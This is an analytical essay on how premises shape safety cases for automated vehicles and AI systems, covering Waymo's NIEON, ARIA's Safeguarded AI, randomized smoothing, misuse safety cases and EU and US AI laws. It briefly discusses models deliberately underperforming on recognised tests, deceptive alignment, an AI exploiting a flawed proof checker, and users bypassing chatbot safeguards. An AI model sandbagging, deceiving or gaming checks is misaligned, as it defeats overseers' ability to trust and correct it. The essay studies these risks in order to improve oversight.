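A manufacturer's model can also be better than the regulator's. Researchers at Waymo, which operates robotaxis, have developed a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It reacts when events differ from what it expected, so it could respond faster to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift. Olleja and colleagues suggest considering this approach for future models because neither model in Regulation 157 accounts properly for urgency. Regulation 185 would let Waymo use NIEON without waiting for governments to amend a treaty text. But Waymo would then be proposing its own standard for judging its cars, so an assessor would want to test NIEON on near-crashes that Waymo had not selected.

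### Simulation with documented limits

Manufacturers will rely heavily on simulation for these safety cases, because dangerous situations are rare on the road and risky to stage on a track. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. A late amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to June 10, 2026, requires manufacturers to document the scope and identify the limitations of each simulation toolchain, the set of linked programs that simulate the car, its sensors, the road and the traffic.

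Suppose a manufacturer has checked its simulated camera against recordings from dry highways. It should list dry highways as the scope and, for example, spray from trucks as a limitation. If its safety case uses the same simulator to argue that the car is safe in heavy rain, an assessor can see the mismatch without running any tests. The FDA similarly asks whether a validation test is close enough to a device's intended use.

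The duty to document limits works only for limits that the manufacturer knows about. A simulator's world model includes the drivers around the car, who may be more predictable than real drivers. A simulator in which nobody speeds up while cutting in would give misleading results for three of Olleja and colleagues' 38 cases. A manufacturer that had never looked at near-crashes might not think to list this limitation.

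Assessors can run their own tests to confirm the safety case. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of how they might choose the scenarios, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. An assessor could consider the description of the system, its intended operating conditions, and the claims and scenarios in the safety case. Any virtual tests should stay within what the toolchain can do. Choosing scenarios this way makes it easy to check the manufacturer's claims, but an assessor who draws every scenario from the safety case will miss any the manufacturer left out. Inside Global Tech expects regulators also to audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, which would help fill that gap.

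The European Union already had similar rules for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines a safety management system with set traffic scenarios and criteria for virtual toolchains. Under the regulation as adopted, assessors consider five properties of a simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has since written technical guidance on making this assessment.

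The EU regulation also partly constrains a premise that manufacturers choose. Manufacturers define their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the 2022 text gives an indicative figure of one fatality per 10 million hours of operation. They may use other measures if they can show that the risk is still reasonable compared with similar transport. An assessor therefore has a number to start from, and a manufacturer that wants a weaker one has to justify it. It is still hard to verify before launch that a vehicle meets the figure, since under the 3/n rule a developer would need about 30 million hours without a fatality.

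### The United States

The United States helped lead the work on Global Technical Regulation 26 and voted for it, but the vote did not create a federal rule. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the country's road safety regulator, explains that each party is expected to begin incorporating some or all of a new template into its own law. A country that finds it can't must explain why in writing. NHTSA asked for comments on whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with existing American safety standards, and how it might affect innovation.

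For now, NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance, which a company could follow closely or ignore. In July 2026, it opened a year-long consultation on topics including safety cases and safety management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative, by contrast, told the UN working party in January that the country's national regulation would add more detailed provisions to the template, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) reports.

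### Fixed models or flexible safety cases

With a fixed model, two authorities that simulate the same cut-in should get the same result. The code for model 2 is public, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Under Regulation 185, one manufacturer might compare its car with a simulated driver and another with crash statistics, and nobody could easily tell which had met the higher standard. Because countries recognize one another's approvals, a manufacturer could also look for a lenient authority, much as Shapiro said software vendors did with evaluators. The UN has set up workshops for authorities and manufacturers to discuss how they apply the rules, and the first was held on October 15, 2026.

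Flexible rules suit new designs better. Regulation 157's model drivers can only brake, and they cover three highway scenarios, so they can't show what a careful driver would do when a delivery van blocks a narrow street. Regulators would have to write and validate a new model for each situation like this, and cars would probably change faster than the models. Some manufacturers now use a single neural network for the whole driving task, from camera images to steering. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan collected feedback from governments and industry and reported a common view that Regulation 185 is generally applicable to these systems. Japan had earlier warned that these systems' decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce, which would make a safety case about them harder to check.

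The flexible approach also moves work from the people who write the regulation to those who approve each car. A good model driver is difficult to build, but regulators need to build only one for each type of situation. Under Regulation 185, somebody must judge the manufacturer's comparator, simulations and management system for every approval. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that a small office can struggle to oversee a large company's safety work, and automated driving may be harder to assess than an aircraft stabilizer.

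Manufacturers have more room for favorable choices when they select the comparator themselves, though they also try to influence fixed models. In July 2021, the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA submitted a paper to the UN titled "Concerns with proposed ALKS performance model" (listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*). In June 2026, both associations welcomed the new rules and praised their flexibility. A lobbyist who weakens a fixed model helps every manufacturer, and a mistake in the model affects every car that depends on it. But the model is public, so Olleja and colleagues could find its faults without access to any company's safety case.

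An authority applying Regulation 185 can still run the two older models in the situations they cover. Model 1 brakes later than most of the real drivers in the near-crash study, so if a manufacturer's reference driver crashes in a cut-in that model 1 avoids, the manufacturer should have to explain why that driver counts as competent and careful.

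## Premises in AI safety proofs and safety cases

UN Regulation 157 needed a model driver for only three highway scenarios, and one of its two models still braked too late. An advanced AI system might write software, run a water plant or advise millions of people, so a proof that it is safe needs premises about much more of the world. Some researchers want to write those premises into a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings. AI companies rely more on safety cases, which are built from tests and expert judgment and also have premises.

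### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts: a world model of the AI's surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier checks that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the chance of a violation. Nobody has to understand how the AI works internally, because its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them.

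Suppose an AI sets the chlorine dose for a town's water. In the engineers' world model, the concentration is the dose divided by the flow, and the flow is always between 100 and 300 liters a second. The specification requires a concentration between 0.5 and 4 milligrams per liter (the numbers are invented). If the AI proposes 300 milligrams a second, the verifier calculates a concentration of 1 at the highest flow and 3 at the lowest, and approves the dose. It blocks a dose of 500 because the concentration could reach 5.

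If a closed valve cuts the flow to 60 liters a second, the approved dose also gives 5 milligrams per liter. The engineers' range was too narrow, though the verifier made no mistake.

### Who would write and approve each part

Engineers can write a world model by hand when they know the environment well, as they do for aircraft controllers. For more complicated environments, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write the model or learn it from data. They rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is level 1, and a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited is level 3.

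Some proponents of AI safety proofs say the specification should reflect the risks that society accepts and "ideally be determined by collective deliberation". An AI could search for the proof, since a program with a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it.

They put the burden of showing safety on the developer, and expect regulators and the public to challenge its premises. They leave open which body would approve a world model. In practice the developer would probably write the first draft, with the same conflict of interest as a company choosing how hard to assume other cars will brake.

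AI-written models are also hard to check. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that realistic applications offer no correct model to compare them with. Yu (2026) writes in *Towards Safe World Models* that good predictions are not enough, because errors elsewhere, such as in the observations or in how the system evaluates its plans, can still lead to unsafe decisions. A model that predicts the town's water flow almost perfectly for a year could still be wrong on the day the valve closes.

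### The case against modelling the world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the program would not fail because of bugs, not that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk on Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

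Biology is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could screen orders for synthetic DNA and verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a limit. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would mean simulating a whole human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Someone would also have to measure the body's starting state, and Google researchers needed years to map one-millionth of a human brain. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, the modeller would not know whose minds to include, because anyone could forward its answers to anyone else.

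Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part design only moves the problem, because the developer still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time listing what could go wrong and explaining why it would or wouldn't.

These objections are convincing against a promise that a general-purpose AI will never hurt anyone, but they are weaker against narrow guarantees, which require modeling much less of the world.

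### Partial models, cautious ranges and run-time checks

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only enough detail to express the specification. One of their simpler examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A reader commenting on Dickson's post similarly argues that checking for particular dangerous products does not require simulating a human body. But the list of pathogens is then a premise, and a harmful sequence missing from the list will pass the check.

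Where knowledge is poor, a model can also be less specific. For example, it can allow a range of human behavior rather than predict it, and require the proof to hold for the whole range. The AI may then be able to do less. If the engineers widen the range of flows to 50–300 liters a second, only doses between 150 and 200 milligrams a second satisfy the specification. If they widen it to 30–300, no dose does, and the verifier blocks every dose. The developer would then be tempted to narrow the range again, regardless of the flow records.

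Run-time checks can detect when a premise is false during operation. The plant could keep the range of 100–300 and add a flow meter. When the meter reads less than 100, a simpler backup controller takes over and cuts the dose. The backup may not be able to stop dosing altogether, since untreated water is dangerous too. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which need a backup that can bring them to a safe state. The proof then depends on the meter being accurate and the backup reacting in time, both of which engineers can test. But monitoring works only if it detects the mismatch before harm occurs, so it would do little against bad medical advice that injures people months later.

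Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Someone still has to estimate ε. If ε is 0.001 and the AI makes one decision a minute, the guarantee is 0.999⁶⁰, or 94%, for an hour, but only 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or 24%, for a day. This is one reason to approve an AI's plans only for short periods.

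Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious reply is that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to plan reliably in the real world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This does not help a regulator much, because an accurate model might exist only as billions of numbers inside a neural network, and they acknowledge that models of human behavior may have to trade accuracy against being understandable. Their stronger argument is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

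### Safeguarded AI changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through a program that Dalrymple first directed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the budget as £59 million. ARIA originally planned to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

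ARIA has since dropped the part of the program that would have developed specialized AI. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to software tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. In the revised program plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann added that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The program is due to end in late 2027.

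ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, and it still hopes to extend the methods to physical systems. But the changes also move the program to an area where world models are easier to write, because software follows exact rules. Some of the earlier projects continued, and one team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry to help model supply chains, which shows how much work it takes to model a human organization.

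ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting Android devices. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), required teams to state their threat models and assumptions and to publish their specifications and proofs. An independent team watches the work and spends one week in every eight trying to break the result. ARIA's stated reason is that the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may leave out real attacks, and assumptions may fail in use.

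One of ARIA's sample projects is a proof that only authorized devices can reach the computers on a private network. The proof assumes that the underlying encryption and the service that issues identities work correctly, so it would not cover a device with a fraudulently issued identity. The call also excludes phishing, misconfigured systems and tampering with suppliers. By the estimate ARIA uses, attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even a completely successful proof could leave most of that cost unaddressed.

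### Certified robustness and the size of a change

For neural networks that classify images, researchers can already prove a much narrower property called certified robustness, which means that changing an image by less than a certain amount will not change the network's answer. Suppose the network's top answer scores m higher than the next, and a change of size s can shrink that lead by at most L × s. The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than m/L. In large networks, the smallest L that anyone can prove is often so high that the guarantee is useless.

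Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analyzed a method that works for larger networks. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image and gives the most common answer. If a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, produces that answer, it cannot change for any alteration smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and p is 84%, R is about 0.5. The system estimates p from samples, so the guarantee comes with a small chance of error.

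The developer chooses which size of change to report and how to measure it. Here the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening each by 1/255, a difference nobody would notice, is a change of about 1.5, three times the certified size, so the proof does not cover it. The proof also does not cover a white sticker placed over a black patch of 50 by 50 pixels, which is a change of about 87.

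Accuracy falls as the certified change gets larger. In tests on a standard set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49% of images at a size of 0.5, and for 37% at a size of 1. A developer who wants an impressive percentage therefore has a reason to choose a small size. A regulator could ask for a size based on measurements, such as how much the images from a car's camera vary in rain. It should also remember that the certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may be wrong.

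The method is harder to apply to a chatbot because adding the single word "not" to a request reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and mean the same thing. If a developer certified a chatbot against changes of up to three words, the guarantee would be valid but would cover little of the variation in how people actually write.

### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

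No certificate covers everything a chatbot might help someone do, so developers use structured arguments about catastrophic risks. The simplest is an inability argument, which says that a model cannot cause a particular harm because it isn't capable enough. It usually needs these premises:

- The developer has identified the main ways in which the model could contribute to the harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real thing.
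- The tests draw out the model's full ability, including what it could do with better instructions, extra tools or more training.
- The model is not deliberately performing worse because it recognizes a test.
- Nobody will give the model the missing ability after its release.

The premise about full ability is especially doubtful, because testers have limited time and users collectively have far more. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways past its safeguards within a day. That episode concerned safeguards, but testers measuring ability face the same disadvantage.

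The developer also has to assume how many attempts a real user would make. If a model fails a task in all 300 independent attempts, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on its success rate. Someone who can try 500 times and can tell when the model succeeds might still get about five successes.

If the model recognizes tests and deliberately fails them, it will also fail more tests of the same type, so adding such tests cannot show whether it is holding back. The developer needs separate evidence about the model's behavior, or safeguards that would work even if the model had the ability being tested.

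### How expert estimates become a yearly risk

Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary developer. The developer pays a red team to test the safeguards by trying to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It records how long this takes and feeds the results into an "uplift model", which estimates how much risk the AI adds.

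The model concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts estimate how long novices would keep trying to cause large-scale harm and how likely they would be to succeed. If n(t) is the number of attempts a year that last for time t, s(t) is the chance that one succeeds, and H is the average harm from a success, then

yearly harm = H × Σ n(t) × s(t),

where Σ means adding up the results for every length of attempt. The developer calculates this with and without the AI and subtracts.

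The table gives an example with invented numbers. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes about five months. A novice who gives up after one month gets no help from the AI. One who persists for six months gets one month of help, and one who persists for two years gets 19 months.

| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Chance of success without the AI | With the AI, no safeguards | With the AI and safeguards |
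|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 6 months | 9 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 years | 1 | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.019 | 0.23 | 0.049 |

If each successful attempt kills 1,000 people on average, the AI adds about 211 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 30 with them. A developer whose limit is 50 would release it with the safeguards.

The result depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. If two novices a year would persist for two years instead of one, the added risk doubles to 60 deaths and exceeds the limit of 50, which the developer also chose. Experts have no good records to show which number is right. If the safeguards delay a determined user by one month instead of five, the added risk is about 100 deaths.

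Clymer and colleagues state many of these premises in the safety case as claims that need support. The test requests must represent what novices would ask for, and the red team must be more competent on average than novices are. The safeguards and the model must behave in use as they did in the tests. An especially broad claim is that the AI adds risk of this kind only by helping novices along one route. If the AI also helps experts, or novices who take another route, the calculation leaves that harm out.

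Safeguards can also fail suddenly, so the developer keeps testing after release and promises to bring rising risk under control within a month. In the example, a complete failure lasting one month would raise the year's total to about 45 deaths, still under the limit, and one lasting two months would raise it to about 60. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure an arbitrary stand-in, and a real developer would have to show it can react that fast. Barrett and colleagues found little confidence in a similar promise in the cyberattack safety case they studied.

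This method lets a reviewer see which estimate to dispute. Clymer and colleagues published an interactive version of their model. A developer that simply called its safeguards "robust" would be making similar assumptions without showing them.

### A critique from safety engineers

Safety engineers have used safety cases for decades, and some think AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reviewed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and object that they concentrate on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not just because it passed its final tests. In their view, a safety case for AI should similarly cover the choice of training data, the training methods, and the period from release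 until the developer retires the model.

Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which hazards count. A 2024 framework by Clymer and other researchers concentrates on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues note that a model with the wrong goals could cause many smaller harms, such as damaging users' mental health by flattering them. It is unclear whether such a fault counts as a hazard only if it could kill thousands. If the developer decides, it can shorten its safety case by defining a problem as too small to include.

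The criticism about timing applies less to Clymer and colleagues' misuse case, which requires testing for as long as the model is in use, though that case barely addresses training. It applies more to inability arguments based on a single round of tests before release. Feakins and colleagues found that one such argument, about cyberattacks, based a claim of no new risk directly on test results without explaining why the results supported it. A reader would expect that explanation to include premises such as "the tests draw out the model's full ability".

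Their proposal still leaves the choice of premises to developers. Their example argument that an AI system will not lead to catastrophe covers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which an AI only appears to share its developers' aims. They acknowledge that these are two of many, so a full version would need an argument that the list is complete. They also recommend the British principle of reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The "risk owner" judges when to stop. For a frontier model, that would normally be the developer, whose judgment would stand unless a regulator could overrule it.

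### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, finding a proof often took the most work. ARIA reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, general AI models wrote programs and proofs that passed the checker for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, but only 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, including a version that a computer can check in Lean. The conjecture had been a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions.

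Mathematicians agreed on what that conjecture says long before anyone proved it, but the developer usually writes both the statement and the proof of a safety theorem. An AI that can prove almost any true statement will easily prove that a chlorine dose is safe for flows of 100 to 300 liters a second, but the proof is no evidence that the flow stays in that range. Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proofs become easier to produce.

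When proofs take little effort to produce, it is also easier to search for convenient premises. If a proof fails for flows of 30 to 300, an AI could try hundreds of narrower ranges overnight and return the widest one that works. The developer would then have a range chosen to fit the proof, not one based on the plant's records. A regulator can use the same tools to check whether the proof still succeeds with the regulator's own range. AI can also help people examine specifications, for instance by finding cases where two versions conflict. Ammann wants tools that show human reviewers hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

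The proof checker also needs more scrutiny, because an AI that searches for any proof the checker will accept may find a flaw in the checker instead of a real proof. ARIA therefore lists the checking software among the things it wants teams to verify.

Even a correct proof from true premises may describe a different system from the one in use. Dickson points out that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it is the system the proof describes, and expects that confirming this would take continuous inspections that AI companies are unlikely to accept. Ammann also treats the problem as unsolved. Cryptography might let a company show that the systems match without revealing its secrets, but Ammann says adapting such methods to systems of this scale needs further work.

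## What AI laws and codes now ask about premises

An AI company can announce that its model is safe without disclosing the premises behind that conclusion. European rules require some developers to write down certain assumptions and their reasons for them. Laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. A regulator who wanted to rely on a developer's safety proof would want to know whether these rules require the developer to state and justify its premises, whether anyone else tests them, and who sees them.

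### Documented assumptions under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the developer, defines the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. It must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, even if the manual forbids that misuse.

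Before selling the system, the provider must prepare technical documentation. Annex IV requires this documentation to cover the key design choices with "the rationale and assumptions made", including assumptions about the people the system is meant for. Article 10 also requires the provider to formulate assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent.

Suppose a hiring tool learns from managers' past ratings of their staff. The provider assumes that the ratings measure how well people worked, and Article 10 requires it to record this assumption. The provider must also examine the data for biases likely to cause discrimination. If managers gave part-time staff lower ratings for equally good work, this examination could show that the assumption is false. But unlike the DO-333 rules for formal proofs about aircraft software, the Act does not require a justification for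 every assumption.

The hiring tool's provider checks its own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to examine the tool's assumptions before it goes on sale. The same is true of most other stand-alone high-risk systems. An independent body examines the documentation for some biometric systems, and for AI in products that already need an independent check, including many medical devices. Authorities can demand the documentation for any high-risk system. An employer who buys the hiring tool gets only the instructions, which must cover the tool's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm.

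None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists other changes, including a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could help providers check assumptions like the one about managers' ratings.

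A system already on the market by the new date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. So the hiring tool could stay on sale for years without the provider having to document its assumptions. The FAA's disclosure policy has a similar gap for assumptions that never change.

### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

The most capable general-purpose models, like those behind the leading chatbots, come under a different part of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. Their providers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms the models could cause. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how they can do this. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance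 another way. The experts who chaired the drafting expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement published by the Future of Life Institute.

A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them, and applies them with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the chance that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that testers failed to draw out its full ability, and that users get around the safeguards. The assumptions that these things won't happen are some of the weakest premises in AI developers' safety arguments.

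Suppose a company decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it can complete 50% of a set of dangerous laboratory-planning tasks. The model completes 38%. The company adds 5 points for better tools that may appear after release and 4 for weaknesses in its testing, which gives 47%, so it goes ahead without the extra safeguards. If its tests actually miss 10 points of ability, the total is 53%, which is over the limit. The Code lists these uncertainties but does not specify how large the allowance for each must be, so the margin is another premise that the developer chooses.

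The company must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and explain how it decided to proceed. It must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the example, one such condition would be a new tool that raised the model's score by 8 points instead of 5. The company must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products.

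This requirement comes closest to asking for a premise list, because the developer has to work out what would make its own argument fail. A company could still meet it with something vague, such as "a major advance in tools". Like manufacturers under the UN vehicle rules, it can also list only the limits it has thought of. A sample framework by METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, builds on the Code and includes open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, which might find some of the limits the company missed.

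Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must treat the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty. If an outside evaluator gets a better result from the model than the company did, this disproves the premise that the company's tests drew out the model's full ability. The evaluator would have much more trouble checking an estimate of how many novices attempt an attack each year.

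The AI Office sees the full documents. The public gets a summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the company can leave out sensitive commercial information. The Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to Orrick, the 2026 amendments expand the Office's enforcement role, but the Office will have to choose which premises are worth checking.

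### Published policies in three American states

Three state laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, phases in its duties in 2027 and 2028. All three place their main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

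The legislatures chose one premise themselves: the list of harms that count. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. A developer can't shorten this list, but the list wouldn't cover a chatbot that damaged thousands of users' mental health one at a time.

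Each company must publish a framework describing how it manages these risks. In California, the framework describes how the company "approaches" matters such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York's slightly stronger wording requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. When a company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its "assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model" and their results.

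None of these provisions mentions assumptions, and a summary can omit them. A company could report that its model failed a dangerous task in all 300 attempts without mentioning how many attempts it expects a determined user to make. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format so that outsiders can verify claims about models more easily, but a summary in that format can still leave out the assumptions.

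The states' strongest tool against a bad premise is probably their ban on false statements. A developer "shall not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. The ban does not cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, California added this exception late in the process, in amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation.

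Suppose a company announces that its testers drew out a model's full ability. If the company knew the testers had only two days and no extra tools, the statement would probably be misleading. If they worked for months and a user later found a trick they had missed, the exception should protect the company. The statement must be reasonable as well as sincere, so the company could be liable for a premise it believed without good grounds. But the ban applies only to what a developer states, and someone has to discover that the statement was false.

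Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts of New York's law required one. Companies in both states must cover their approach to using third parties in their frameworks. They must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a model, though a company could truthfully answer that none were.

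New York may be able to go further without a new law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act. The law lets this office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. That wording seems broad enough to let the office require developers to report the main premises of their risk assessments, though a company might challenge such a rule in court.

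### Can an Illinois auditor question a premise?

From January 1, 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire a third party each year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as an audit of the developer's compliance with the act and an assessment of its internal controls. On that reading, if a framework promises 300 attempts at each dangerous task, the auditor must check whether the company made them but need not assess whether 300 is enough.

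The text gives some support for a broader reading. The same section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who checks compliance with the whole section has to consider whether the company made any. An auditor could hardly do that without examining the premises behind the company's public claims. Another provision allows federal rules to replace the state's if they include equivalent "independent third-party audits of its assessment of catastrophic risks", which suggests that the legislature expected the audits to cover the assessments themselves.

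An auditor can therefore probably question a premise that makes a published claim misleading. But the act doesn't require auditors to test each premise, and a cautious auditor could check only procedures. The audit report must describe its methodology, so readers should be able to tell which kind of audit the company got.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. But the developer still selects and pays the auditor, as software vendors do with laboratories under the Common Criteria, and could switch to a more lenient auditor the next year.

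The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with redactions, for instance to protect trade secrets. State officials also get a redacted copy. The act exempts any unredacted version that officials hold from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently thought officials might obtain one, but the act gives them no clear right to it. If the important premises are trade secrets, the auditor may be the only outsider who reads them.

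### What developers' own frameworks assume

An audit against a company's own framework can't be much stricter than the framework. For example, a promise to "consider" outside testing "as appropriate" is hard to break. In New York, breaking a promise in the framework can cost a company up to $1 million for a first violation, so companies take on more legal risk when they make their promises precise.

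Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more then reviewed all the scores. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it barely mentions it, 25% if it covers it partially and 50% if it covers it moderately well.

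One criterion is whether a framework sets out the assumptions essential to its "assurance processes", meaning its safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. Two such assumptions are that the model is not secretly underperforming on tests and that its written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. For full marks, the company must also stress-test these assumptions and report the results with confidence levels. The table shows the scores for this criterion and two related ones.

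| Developer | Sets out essential assumptions | Justifies that its tests match attackers' efforts | Has outsiders validate its risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Meta | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 10% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| G42 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 75% | 10% |
| Amazon | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 50% |
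| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

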